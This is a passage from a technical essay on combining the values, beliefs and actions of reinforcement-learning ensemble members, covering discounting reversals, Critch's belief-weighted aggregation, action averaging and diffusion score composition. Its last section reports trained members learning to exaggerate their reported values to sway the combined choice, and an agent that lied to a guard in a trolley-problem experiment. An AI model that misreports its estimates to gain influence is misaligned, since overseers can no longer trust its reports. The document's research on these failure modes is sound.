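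The reversal can harm both members. Suppose the agent is due to receive 10 in one step, but can give up 0.1 of reward now to reserve the 14 instead. Each member loses 0.1, for a total of 0.2, and the switch is worth 0.84, so the agent switches. One step later, switching back to the 10 is worth 0.4, so the agent gives up another 0.1. Both members get the 10 they would have had anyway, but each has lost 0.1 twice, and the agent also fails the unanimity check.

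Members with the same reward function but different discount factors may still have different goals. Sometimes the discount factors differ only for technical reasons, since *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that lower ones tend to make learning more stable. The designer can then say which discount factor is right, but there may be no right one if the discount factors express what the members want.

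Silviu Pitis gives an example about procrastination in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. At each step the agent either plays, which pays 0.5 to a member with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, which pays 0.3 to a member with a discount factor of 0.9. The totals for four plans are:

- play forever: 1.00
- work forever: 3.00
- play once, then work forever: 3.20
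- play twice, then work forever: 3.18

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same totals, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Better forecasts of the shared policy's behavior would not help. Members that learn with local SARSA already account for that behavior, but this example has only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state will behave the same tomorrow whatever the agent does today. The agent plays every time because playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3.

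### Why fixed weights cannot work

Pitis showed that the problem is general. He keeps Harsanyi's premises about expected utility and shared indifference, and adds two axioms:

1. Dynamic consistency: what each member and the combined agent prefer today for tomorrow is what they will prefer tomorrow.
2. Technical conditions: the rule can handle any members that maximize expected utility and are dynamically consistent, and every member's preferences can make a difference.

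No combined preference meets all these conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The proof for two members is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the members' values. Take two ways of continuing from the next step, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much better the first is for each member, as measured at that step. Measured one step earlier, each member's difference shrinks by its own discount factor. Dynamic consistency requires the combined difference to shrink by a single discount factor γ:

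w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

For two continuations that are equally good for member 1 but not for member 2, Δ₁ is 0, so γ must equal γ₂. Similarly, a pair that is equally good for member 2 but not for member 1 shows that γ must equal γ₁. The equation can therefore hold for all continuations only if the members have the same discount factor. In the first example, the combined difference between waiting and taking the 10 is −0.4 at the moment of choice and 0.84 one step earlier, and multiplying by a positive γ cannot turn one into the other.

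### What the agent has to remember

The proof assumes that the weights in a state are the same however the agent got there. Pitis drops this assumption and multiplies each member's weight by its discount factor after every step:

wᵢ ← wᵢγᵢ

When the agent chooses between 10 and 14, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are 14 and 14.84, as planned, so the agent waits. In the procrastination example, playing a second time is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work on the second day and keeps working.

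The agent has to store one extra number per member, the product of that member's discount factors so far divided by the product of the agent's own. It does not need to store past rewards, which an agent with a nonlinear scalarization may have to do. If the discount factors are constant, a count of the steps taken is enough. But Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the state and action, in which case the members' weights in a given state can depend on how the agent got there.

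The combined reward is non-Markovian, meaning the same action in the same state can earn a different amount depending on what came before. Adding the extra numbers to the state makes the task an ordinary Markov decision process again. The axioms do not determine the agent's own discount factor. This factor rescales all the weights equally, so it affects comparisons between histories but not the agent's choices after a given history.

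The repair gradually shifts weight to the patient member. After ten steps in the first example, member 1 has only about 0.3% as much weight as member 2. The repair also commits the agent to its initial trade-off, which is hard to defend if the members' preferences change or if later generations have a claim of their own. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes some of the current starting weight back in at every step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how long past commitments last.

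He tried this on a version of the example in which the agent's taste shifts over ten steps from constant play to occasional play, and valued each result by the agent's initial preferences. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, the agent has no commitments and the value falls to 2.635. A small departure from strict consistency thus lowers the value for the first decision-maker by about 3% and gives later preferences some influence.

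### A bet on a coin

Different beliefs cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose that two members share a prize, and each values the whole prize at 30, half of it at 20 and nothing at 0. The agent will see a coin toss. Member 1 thinks the probability of heads is 0.9, and member 2 thinks it is 0.1. The agent could split the prize evenly or use the toss as a bet, giving the whole prize to member 1 on heads and to member 2 on tails. Each member expects 27 from the bet and 20 from the split.

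Before the toss, an agent with equal weights ranks the bet first, by 54 to 40. After the toss, whichever way the coin lands, paying the winner is worth 30 in total and splitting is worth 40, so the agent splits the prize. It fails the plan check, and also the unanimity check because both members wanted the bet.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that no other fixed weights solve this. The proof's example uses a cake that a robot's sensors may register as red or green, in place of the coin used here. If member 1's share of the weight is above 2/3, the agent gives member 1 everything whatever the coin shows. If the share is below 1/3, the agent gives member 2 everything, and if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent splits. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 there are ties, but however the agent breaks them, one member expects at most 20.

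Critch then works out what a Pareto-optimal policy must do. Here a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both members, with each judging by its own beliefs before the agent starts. This holds exactly when, for some starting weights, the policy maximizes the following sum after every history h:

Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(h)Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h]

Pᵢ(h) is the probability member i assigned to the observations so far, given the agent's actions, and Eᵢ is the expectation under member i's beliefs. Each new observation therefore multiplies a member's weight by the probability the member assigned to it. After heads, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Paying member 1 is then worth 27 and splitting is worth 20, so the agent honors the bet.

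The proof imagines a hidden switch that determines both whose model of the world is true and whose utility counts. The starting weights are the probabilities of its two positions. A policy is Pareto optimal for the members exactly when, for some starting weights, it is optimal for a single agent facing this imaginary problem. That agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so it gives more weight to the member that predicts better. If the members have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

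Such an agent passes the plan check. Its choices also fit a utility function over whole histories, but this function must value a prize for member 1 more after heads than after tails, although neither member cares about the coin. If the members' discount factors also differ, the agent can multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor and probability at every step.

### The frozen lake experiment

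*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested this on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. Member 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Member 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes a move fail with probability 0.2.

In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned around after eight moves and went to goal 1. Each success multiplied member 1's weight by 1 and member 2's by 0.8, so after eight successes member 1's weight relative to member 2's had grown about sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move failed. Member 1's model gave failure zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

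Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing member would be tempted to quit. At each step, they estimated what it expected to receive by simulating the rest of the episode in the world it believed in. Member 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned around, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, member 1 knew after one move that it would get nothing.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but is too small to show how well the method would work in practice. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that the agent computes its policy from known models and does not learn from rewards. Another doubted that members could state their beliefs precisely enough, or that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy over a fairer one.

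### Combining beliefs and values separately

A more familiar approach is to give the group one set of probabilities and one utility function. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make only Pareto optimal decisions. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions.

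The coin example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose the group puts weight r on member 1 and 1 − r on member 2. Giving the whole prize to member 1 is worth 30r, and giving it to member 2 is worth 30(1 − r). The bet's value is an average of these two, weighted by the group's probability of heads, so it cannot exceed the larger one. At r = 1/2 all three options are worth 15, but the split is worth 20. The group therefore never chooses the bet, whatever probability it gives to heads.

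Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for members whose preferences satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which extend expected utility to people with their own subjective probabilities. According to Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, if members differ enough in beliefs and values, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and respects strict unanimous preferences must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. No rule can satisfy both Savage's axioms and a stronger unanimity condition for such members.

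Mongin responds by giving up unanimity in some cases. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some dislike the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the others love that way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin calls this agreement spurious, because the two groups have opposite reasons, and argues that it gives nobody else a reason to build the bridge.

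The coin bet is open to a similar objection. If the true probability of heads is p, the members' expected values from the bet are 30p and 30(1 − p), which always add up to 30, while the split gives them a total of 40. They can't both be right to expect 27 from the bet. A designer who cares about what members actually receive therefore has a reason to refuse the bet, although one who needs both members to agree to the policy in advance has a reason to accept it.

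Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the objection with two men who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, and is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.1 from the duel and 0 from calling it off. If their beliefs are averaged, each has an even chance of winning and expects −2. Gilboa and colleagues require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's beliefs must then be a linear combination of the members' beliefs, and its utility a linear combination of their utilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also arrives at separate averaging of beliefs and utilities, but does so by counting unanimity only under beliefs that the group considers reasonable. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective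 Decisions* (2025) finds, however, that a severe impossibility can return when members hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one, even if they all share the same range.

Averaging beliefs also brings back the problem with plans. In a version of the duel from Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), the second man may have a better weapon, and he does not mind dying. The group's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. With averaged beliefs, the group would refuse the duel at first, but would plan to allow it if it learned that the second man had no better weapon, since the duel would then be worth about 0.08. But when both men learn this and update their beliefs, the average of their new beliefs makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group refuses it.

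The logarithmic pool avoids this, because updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. The duel in this example is worth 0.01 either way. Dietrich considers groups that respect unanimity when all beliefs agree, and whose preferences depend continuously on their members' preferences. Dietrich proves that, apart from a special case with only two possible states, such a group can stay rational over time only by adding utilities and pooling beliefs logarithmically. A group that does this passes the plan check but still rejects some bets that all its members want.

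### Members trained on different data

Ensemble members that learned from different data have different implicit models of the world. A robot that trained on dry floors and one that trained on ice will predict different results for the same action, and each one's Q-values include its own predictions. Their disagreement does not meet the assumption in Critch's theorem that members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that if one member knows that another has seen something it has not, it should treat the other's beliefs as evidence.

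An example from Mongin shows what pooling can miss. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, see only their own, and put it back. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other ball would have to be white too. Both the linear and the logarithmic pool give 10%. But anyone who knows the setup can work out from the two answers that both balls are white, so the total must be even. Combining the members' probabilities is therefore a poor substitute for training one model on all the data, if the engineers still have it.

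If the members share a reward, the shifting weights are easy to justify, because the imaginary switch then determines only whose model is true, and the weights are ordinary probabilities that each model is true. Buchak (2014) and her co-authors argue that a group with the same values but different opinions should update its shared probabilities by Bayes' rule, because otherwise someone could offer it a series of bets that guarantees a loss. An ensemble that keeps averaging with equal weights ignores its evidence about which member to trust. However, a standard Q-network does not give probabilities for what the agent will observe next, so the engineer would need a separate predictive model for each member.

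If the members have different rewards, the same update gives more control to the goal of whichever member had the more relevant data. Suppose a fast robot's model gives each move a 90% chance of success and a battery-saving robot's model gives it 80%. If 90 of the next 100 moves succeed, equal weights become about 39 to 1 in favor of speed, although speed has not become more important. Critch's members would accept this because each expected its own predictions to be more accurate and so to gain weight, but trained networks are combined without any such agreement.

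An engineer who wants to keep the original trade-off can combine the models, weighting each by how well it predicts, combine the rewards with fixed weights, and then compute new Q-values from the combined model and reward. Pitis also favors common probabilities where possible, because the bargain between members with different beliefs leads to worse results when the agent is better informed than the members.

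## Averaging continuous actions

Many agents output continuous actions instead of choosing from a list. A driving policy outputs a steering angle, and a robot arm's policy outputs a torque for each joint. The average of two steering angles is another steering angle, so the combined agent can take an action that no member proposed.

The members' outputs determine what an engineer can combine. A deterministic policy outputs a single action. A Gaussian policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve and draws its action from that curve. Diffusion policies, now common in robotics, can represent distributions with several peaks, such as one that favors passing an obstacle on the left or the right but not going through the middle.

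### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and hits it if the steering value is between −0.5 and 0.5. Member 1 passes on the left and draws its action from N(−1, 0.2²), a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.2. Member 2 passes on the right and draws from N(1, 0.2²). Each member alone hits the obstacle about 0.6% of the time.

| Combining rule | Combined action | Chance of a collision |
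|---|---|---|
| Average of the two means | 0 | 100% |
| Unweighted product | N(0, 0.14²) | 99.96% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | N(0, 0.2²) | 98.8% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | N(−1, 0.2²) or N(1, 0.2²), half the time each | 0.6% |

The product centers on 0 because multiplying Gaussians adds up the squared distances in their exponents:

(x + 1)² + (x − 1)² = 2x² + 2

This sum is smallest at 0. Multiplying policies worked well when two drivers had to choose between swerving and braking, because both gave braking a probability of 30%. Here, each member's density at 0 is only about four millionths of its peak. But at 1, member 1's density is about 10⁻²² of its peak, so the product of the densities is still largest at 0.

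The normalizer Z of the logarithmic pool gives some warning. It was 0.47 for the two drivers and is about 0.000004 here because the members' policies barely overlap. But Z measures only disagreement, and two members setting a thermostat could disagree just as strongly even though the midpoint would suit both fairly well.

The failure comes from the Gaussians more than from the multiplication. A Gaussian has only one peak, so member 1 cannot represent that passing on the right is also safe. If member 1 instead goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and member 2 does the reverse, the logarithmic pool goes left and right equally often and hits the obstacle less than 1% of the time.

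The linear pool is safe only if the agent keeps to its draw instead of drawing a new member at every step.

### What the mean, the median and the densest region maximize

If member i proposes action aᵢ, three common ways of finding a center correspond to three utilitarian sums:

- The mean minimizes Σᵢ (a − aᵢ)².
- The median minimizes Σᵢ |a − aᵢ|.
- The densest region maximizes the number of members with |a − aᵢ| ≤ h, for some small distance h.

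The mean is the utilitarian choice if each member's loss grows with the square of the distance from its proposal. If losses grow in proportion to distance, the median is the utilitarian choice. Moving the action slightly to the right hurts every member whose proposal lies to the left and helps every member whose proposal lies to the right by the same amount, so the total loss is lowest where the two groups are equally large. The densest region of proposals is best if members value all actions within a small distance of their proposals equally and gain nothing from actions further away.

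Averaging also works for many other utilities. If every member's utility Qᵢ is concave in the action, the mean action ā satisfies

Qᵢ(ā) ≥ (1/n) Σⱼ Qᵢ(aⱼ) for every member i

The right-hand side is member i's expected utility under random dictatorship, where the agent draws one of the n members at random and takes its action. If utilities are concave, averaging therefore gives every member at least as much expected utility as random dictatorship. With the obstacle in the way, the utilities are not concave, and random dictatorship gives both members higher expected utility than averaging.

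Even with quadratic losses, using the plain mean assumes that a given distance from a member's preferred action is equally bad for every member. If member i loses kᵢ(a − aᵢ)², the utilitarian choice is the weighted mean Σkᵢaᵢ/Σkᵢ. A product of Gaussians uses weights proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is member i's standard deviation. If member 1's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would have four times member 2's weight, and the product would center on −0.6. As with softmax temperatures, the member that acts less randomly has more influence.

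A utility maximizer must also choose an available action, but plain averaging can produce an unavailable one. If the only options are −1 and 1, their average, 0, is not available. When n agents have equal quadratic losses, the total loss from action a is n(a − ā)² plus a constant, where ā is the mean of their preferred actions. A utility maximizer would therefore take the available action closest to ā.

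### Single-peaked preferences

The median has a second justification that needs no common unit. Preferences over a line of actions are single-peaked if each member has a favorite and, of any two actions on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. By Duncan Black's result about speeds, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of members is odd, the median favorite wins every two-way vote. The median member and everyone whose favorite lies to the left prefer the median to any action on its right, and together they make up more than half of the members. The same argument works for actions on its left. The median is also harder than the mean to shift by exaggerating.

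In the obstacle example, preferences are not single-peaked. Member 1 ranks −1 first, but it ranks 1 above 0 because 1 avoids a crash. The median can then fail too. If two members steer to −1, two to 1, and a faulty fifth to 0, the median is 0, which causes a crash.

When actions have several dimensions, engineers often take the median of each component separately. Suppose a spacecraft has three thrusters and each of three members wants to fire a different one at full power. Every thruster then has two votes for 0 and one for full power, so the component-wise median fires none. If doing nothing is the worst option for all three members, the component-wise median fails the unanimity check.

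### Experiments with averaged and voted actions

Majority voting needs some adjustment for continuous actions, because two members rarely propose exactly the same one. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the mean and the component-wise median with three other rules:

- Binning divides the action space into equal bins, finds the bin with the most proposals, and takes their average or the bin's center.
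- The density rule picks the proposal with the most others close to it.
- The data-center rule removes the proposal furthest from the mean, recomputes the mean, and repeats until two proposals remain. It then averages them or picks one at random.

Here is what the rules do if five members approach the obstacle and propose −1.1, −1.0, −0.8, 1.0 and 1.2:

| Rule | Action |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.14 |
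| Median | −0.8 |
| Five bins from −1.5 to 1.5 | A tie between −1.05 and 1.1 |
| Density | −1.0 |
| Data center | −1.05 |

Only the mean causes a collision. Binning produces a tie because a bin edge at −0.9 separates the member at −0.8 from the other two on the left, which is a form of vote splitting.

Duell and Udluft tested the rules on a simulated gas turbine and on swinging up a hanging pole. They wanted to reduce the risk of installing a bad policy on a real turbine, where it could damage the hardware. They trained 25 policies from recorded data for 2,500 epochs each. Some policies were still poor late in training, and longer training did not remove the risk. They then built one ensemble for each of the last 500 epochs, using all 25 policies from that epoch.

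All the ensembles performed reliably on the turbine. On the pole task, every ensemble swung the pole up, though some did so late or held it unsteadily, and many more ensembles than single policies reached a stable position. These results are for the density rule, but Duell and Udluft report that all the rules performed comparably. The 500 ensembles all came from the same 25 training runs, so they are not independent evidence.

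They also used an extremely small distance scale, r, for the density rule. Each proposal at distance d from another adds exp(−d²/r²) to the other's density, with r = 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. A proposal only 0.003 away therefore adds about 0.0001. Unless several members propose nearly identical actions, for example by all pushing with maximum force, the rule picks almost arbitrarily among the proposals.

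*SEERL* (2020) applied similar rules to simulated walking and swimming robots. It trains one network, saves copies of it at different stages and combines five of them. The ensemble scored higher than soft actor-critic, the algorithm it was built on, in five of six tasks, including 11,658 against 7,269 for a running robot. These scores are for the whole method, so they do not show which combining rule is best. *SEERL* warns that one extreme action can distort the average, and uses five bins for voting. But the number of bins grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With five bins for each joint command, a two-armed robot with 14 commands would have 5¹⁴, or about 6 billion, bins, so members' actions would almost never fall in the same one.

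If the members also estimate Q-values, they can rate each other's proposed actions. *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (2021) trained five policies, each with its own Q-value estimate, and averaged their actions at test time. It also tried taking the proposed action with the highest average Q-value. Both performed similarly, which suggests that harmful midpoints were rare in its walking tasks. The full method scored 5% to 25% higher than a comparable single agent on the four standard tasks, but part of this gain came from how it explored during training.

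In all these experiments the members shared a reward. Even then, averaging their actions can fail if there are two equally good ones.

### Averaging a robot's earlier predictions

One policy can also form an ensemble with itself. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained a two-armed robot to imitate people. Their policy, ACT, predicts the next k actions at once, which reduces the number of separate decisions in which errors can build up. If the robot makes a new prediction at every step, it has up to k predictions for the current moment, all made at different times. Zhao and colleagues average them with these weights:

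wᵢ = exp(−m·i), with i = 0 for the oldest prediction

For example, if m is 0.01 and there are 100 predictions, the newest has 37% as much weight as the oldest. Averaging makes the robot's movements smoother but delays its response to new observations.

This averaging, called temporal ensembling, raised ACT's success rate by 3.3% across two simulated tasks, each with scripted and human demonstrations. Predicting actions in groups helped much more, raising success without temporal ensembling from 1% with one action at a time to 44% with 100. The full system inserted a battery in 96% of attempts and threaded a cable tie in 20%. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a similar two-armed robot, still uses temporal ensembling.

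Averaging improved a simpler network's performance by 4% but made VINN worse, a method that looks up similar moments in the demonstrations and copies the recorded actions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging helps by smoothing out a network's errors, which copied actions do not have.

The obstacle problem can arise here too. If an earlier prediction goes left around an object and a newer one goes right, their average may hit it. ACT reduces this risk by fixing its "style variable", which represents variation between demonstrations, at the same value whenever it acts, so successive predictions are more likely to follow the same approach.

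### Adding the scores of diffusion policies

Like other diffusion models, a diffusion policy builds its output, here a sequence of actions, by gradually removing noise. At each step, its network estimates the score, the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, written ∇ log p(a). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

∇ log Πᵢ pᵢ(a)^wᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ∇ log pᵢ(a)

An engineer can therefore add the members' scores at every step without computing the normalizer Z, which does not depend on the action. In general, this only approximates sampling from the logarithmic pool. Exact sampling needs the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying the members' distributions and then adding noise. Adding the members' scores instead gives the score of the product of distributions that already contain noise, which can be very different.

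Suppose that two members pass an obstacle on the right 80% of the time and on the left 20%. On the left, both steer to −1. The right side has two narrow gaps separated by a post at 1.0, and member 1 steers to 0.9 while member 2 steers to 1.1. Each peak in their action distributions has a standard deviation of 0.03. The logarithmic pool with equal weights goes left about 98% of the time, because the members agree there. But a sampler that adds their scores goes right about 80% of the time, because 0.9 and 1.1 are almost indistinguishable in the early, noisy steps. In the later steps, the two scores pull equally toward the two gaps, and the car hits the post. Multiplying language models' probabilities one token at a time caused the same error when the output opened with "Grilled".

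Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, used weighted sums of scores to combine robot policies without further training. The method also works for flow policies, a close relative of diffusion policies. For each task, they tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the best. These are average success rates:

| Policies | First alone | Second alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
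| Camera images and 3D points, six two-arm tasks | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| RDT, which follows written instructions, and 3D points, same tasks | 40% | 65% | 72% |
| Diffusion Policy and Mamba Policy, four other tasks | 39% | 30% | 41% |
| π0, which follows written instructions, and Flow Policy, same four tasks | 86% | 60% | 89% |

The largest gain was in placing an empty cup, where the image policy succeeded 42% of the time, the 3D policy 62% and the best mixture 86%. But on a hammering task where the image policy never succeeded, every mixture did worse than the 3D policy, which succeeded 76% of the time. Cao and colleagues found that mixtures often helped if both policies succeeded more than about 30% of the time, and that the stronger policy should usually have more weight. On a real robot, the best mixture placed bottles successfully in 13 of 20 attempts, against 11 and 7 for its component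 policies alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also inflates the averages. If nine mixtures all had a true success rate of 65% and each had 100 independent trials, the best would score about 72% on average. This inflation could account for much of the gain in the two-arm tasks unless the chosen weights were retested on new trials, but it is too small to explain the result for the empty cup.

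Cao and colleagues justify their method by proving that some weighted average of two estimated scores is at least as accurate as the better of the two. This is the usual statistical argument for averaging, so it applies only to members that share a goal. They also describe the combination as a product of the members' densities, but only as an intuition, and they do not measure how close the samples come to that product.

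Tests of two other ways of combining scores make the role of agreement less clear. "Logical AND" is meant to favor actions that both policies find likely, while "logical OR" is meant to sample from a mixture, like a linear pool. In the Square task, two policies that succeeded 2% and 3% of the time reached 48% with AND and 44% with OR, compared with 8% for the weighted sum. If OR merely chose between two policies that almost always fail, it should not succeed nearly half the time, so some of the improvement probably comes from the changed sampling procedure rather than from combining what the two policies learned.

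## Members that learn to exaggerate

A combining rule can use only what the members report, and some training methods teach members to misreport what they expect or prefer.

Suppose a member's output for an action is 5, but the action will earn it only 3. Q-learning and local SARSA both train the output to predict the member's own return, so it falls toward 3, even if the 5 made the combined agent take the member's preferred action. If an engineer instead trains the output on the reward the member gets from the combined action, and a 5 leads to a better action for the member than a 3 does, training keeps the 5 and may raise it further. The member can learn to exaggerate without any concept of lying, because trial and error favors any output that moves the combined action toward what the member prefers.

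Members that share a reward cannot gain at one another's expense, but if they train together, their outputs can still drift away from their best estimates. For example, if one member always steers too far left, the others may learn to steer too far right so that the average is correct. This does no harm until somebody removes a member, which can make the average wrong.

### Exaggeration under averages and sums

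Suppose three members are choosing a continuous action, their favorites are 0, 0.2 and 1, and each loses more the further the action is from its favorite. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.4. Member 1 can bring it down to 0 by reporting −1.2. Member 3 can then raise it to 1 by reporting 4, and member 1 can return it to 0 by reporting −4.2. No set of reports is stable, because some member can always move the average closer to its favorite.

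Limits on the reports stop the escalation. If reports must lie between −1 and 1, they settle at −1, 0.6 and 1. Their average is 0.2, which is what member 2 wants, and the other two members have reached their limits. If the limits are 0 and 1, the reports settle at 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.33. The combined action therefore depends on limits that an engineer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

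The median of the honest reports is 0.2, and no member can improve on it by lying. Any report below 0.2 from member 1 leaves the median unchanged, and any report above 0.2 moves it further from 0. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules prevent members from gaining by lying when preferences are single-peaked. If such a rule uses only the members' favorites and treats all members alike, it must be a median, possibly with some fixed extra votes. With three members and favorites between 0 and 1, two extra votes at 0 turn the median into the lowest favorite, which a designer might want if the action is a speed.

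Summing values also lets members escalate their exaggerations. In the table of five members and four actions, c wins with a total of 44 against 26 for d. Member 5 can get its favorite, d, by reporting 30 instead of 10, which raises d's total to 46. Member 4 can then win c back by reporting 43 instead of 40, and the two can keep raising their reports without end.

A fixed budget prevents this but loses information about how strongly members prefer each action. Suppose each member has 10 points to divide among the actions. Dividing them weakens its support for its favorite, so it puts all 10 on one action. If every member backs its favorite, action a wins with 20 points, just as it won the plurality vote.

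Members that can predict one another's votes may change their votes again. Members 3, 4 and 5 get nothing from a. If all three put all their points on d, it wins by 30 to 20, and no member can then gain by moving its points while the others keep theirs in place.

Multiplying probabilities has a similar weakness if, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo assumed, a member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that member gives it. Suppose two members have equal weights, and member 1 gives the first of two outcomes a probability of 0.8 while member 2 gives it 0.2. The logarithmic pool then gives it 0.5. If member 1 reports 0.99 instead, the pool rises to 0.83, which member 1 prefers.

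### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner without using chance and accept any combination of rankings. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one voter always gets its favorite among them, or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

Asking members for Q-values instead of rankings does not help. Suppose two sets of Q-values rank the actions in the same order, with x above y, but the rule picks x for the first set and y for the second. A member whose true values are the second set gains by submitting the first. A rule that gives members no reason to lie must therefore use only the ranking, so the theorem still applies.

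The theorem does not apply to the median, which is meant only for single-peaked preferences, to random dictatorship, which uses chance, or to a majority vote between two fixed options. It shows only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, not how often such situations arise or whether a learning algorithm would find the lie.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman let trained members vote strategically in their trolley problems. Their method, Nash voting, takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. It has no connection to the Nash product. It works as follows:

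1. Each moral theory starts the episode with the same voting budget.
2. At every step, each theory gives every action a positive or negative vote.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the largest total.
4. The absolute size of the votes comes out of the theory's budget. If a theory overspends, the agent scales its votes down to what is left, and the theory has nothing for the rest of the episode.

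Each theory has its own neural network, which receives the state, the credences and the theory's remaining budget. The networks trained together for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and each learned to maximize its own theory's reward.

The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets because multiplying the budgets can reward splitting a theory into variants. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget. A theory with a budget of 0.4 can cast a vote of 0.63, which loses to the 0.77 of a theory with a budget of 0.6. If the designer splits the first theory into two variants with the same preferences and budgets of 0.2 each, each variant can cast 0.45, and their combined vote of 0.89 wins.

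In the simple trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence determined the action regardless of how many people were on the track. Both theories had learned to cast the largest vote they could for their preferred action, so a weak preference produced as large a vote as a strong one. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity.

They call the second flaw "no compromise". In the double trolley problem, the agent either pushed the large man or did nothing, and apart from minor artifacts it never diverted the trolley. If utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and a budget of 1, it can give pushing 0.6 votes. Deontology has only 0.4 votes to use, whether against pushing or for something else. Pushing therefore always stays ahead by at least 0.2, and the theory with the higher credence never needs to accept its second choice.

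Two changes made these results less extreme. In one experiment, each episode contained two simple trolley problems that shared a single budget, and the number of people in the second was unknown during the first. The theories then saved some votes when little was at stake in the first problem, so the stakes had some influence on the decision. In the other, the networks did not know which opponent they would face in training. Each one played utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology that objected more to diverting the trolley than to pushing the man. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley. The lack of compromise therefore came partly from knowing exactly how the opponent would vote.

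However, training was unstable in both of these experiments. For unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the decision map they judged closest to an equilibrium instead of the last one. When they combined two double trolley problems in one episode, the votes never settled, and it is unclear whether an equilibrium exists. Charging the square of each vote made training even less stable. It sometimes produced compromises, but in another problem the agent lied to a guard to reach the large man and then did not push him. That lie is wrong under deontology and has no benefit under utilitarianism.

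Nash voting had one advantage over variance voting, because adding the doomsday action did not change its choices. Ecoffet and Lehman also wondered whether a theory might learn to create high-stakes situations for its rivals so that they would use up their budgets, but did not investigate this.

### Reports that members cannot choose

The simplest remedy is to stop letting members choose what they report. The engineer instead fits each member's Q-values to its own returns under the combined policy and passes those values to the rule. Ecoffet and Lehman show that this restriction turns Nash voting into variance voting. They require each theory's votes to be its Q-values up to a change of unit and zero point, deduct the square of each vote from the theory's budget, and assume that the sequence of states is fixed. A theory then gets the most influence for its budget by normalizing its Q-values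 exactly as variance voting does. The drawback is that variance voting depends on the menu.

W-learning, which gives control to the member with the most to lose, also keeps the reports honest, although its designer described the members as selfish. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, had several Q-learners compete for control of one robot. Each member i has a weight Wᵢ(s) for every state, and the member with the highest weight chooses the action. The others then observe the reward and the next state, and move their weights toward what they lost:

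Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′,a′))

Here aᵢ is the action member i proposed, and rᵢ and s′ are the reward and next state it got instead. The weight is a prediction of the member's loss, so the member cannot raise it just to win. If another member already takes the action it proposed, its loss is about zero and its weight falls.

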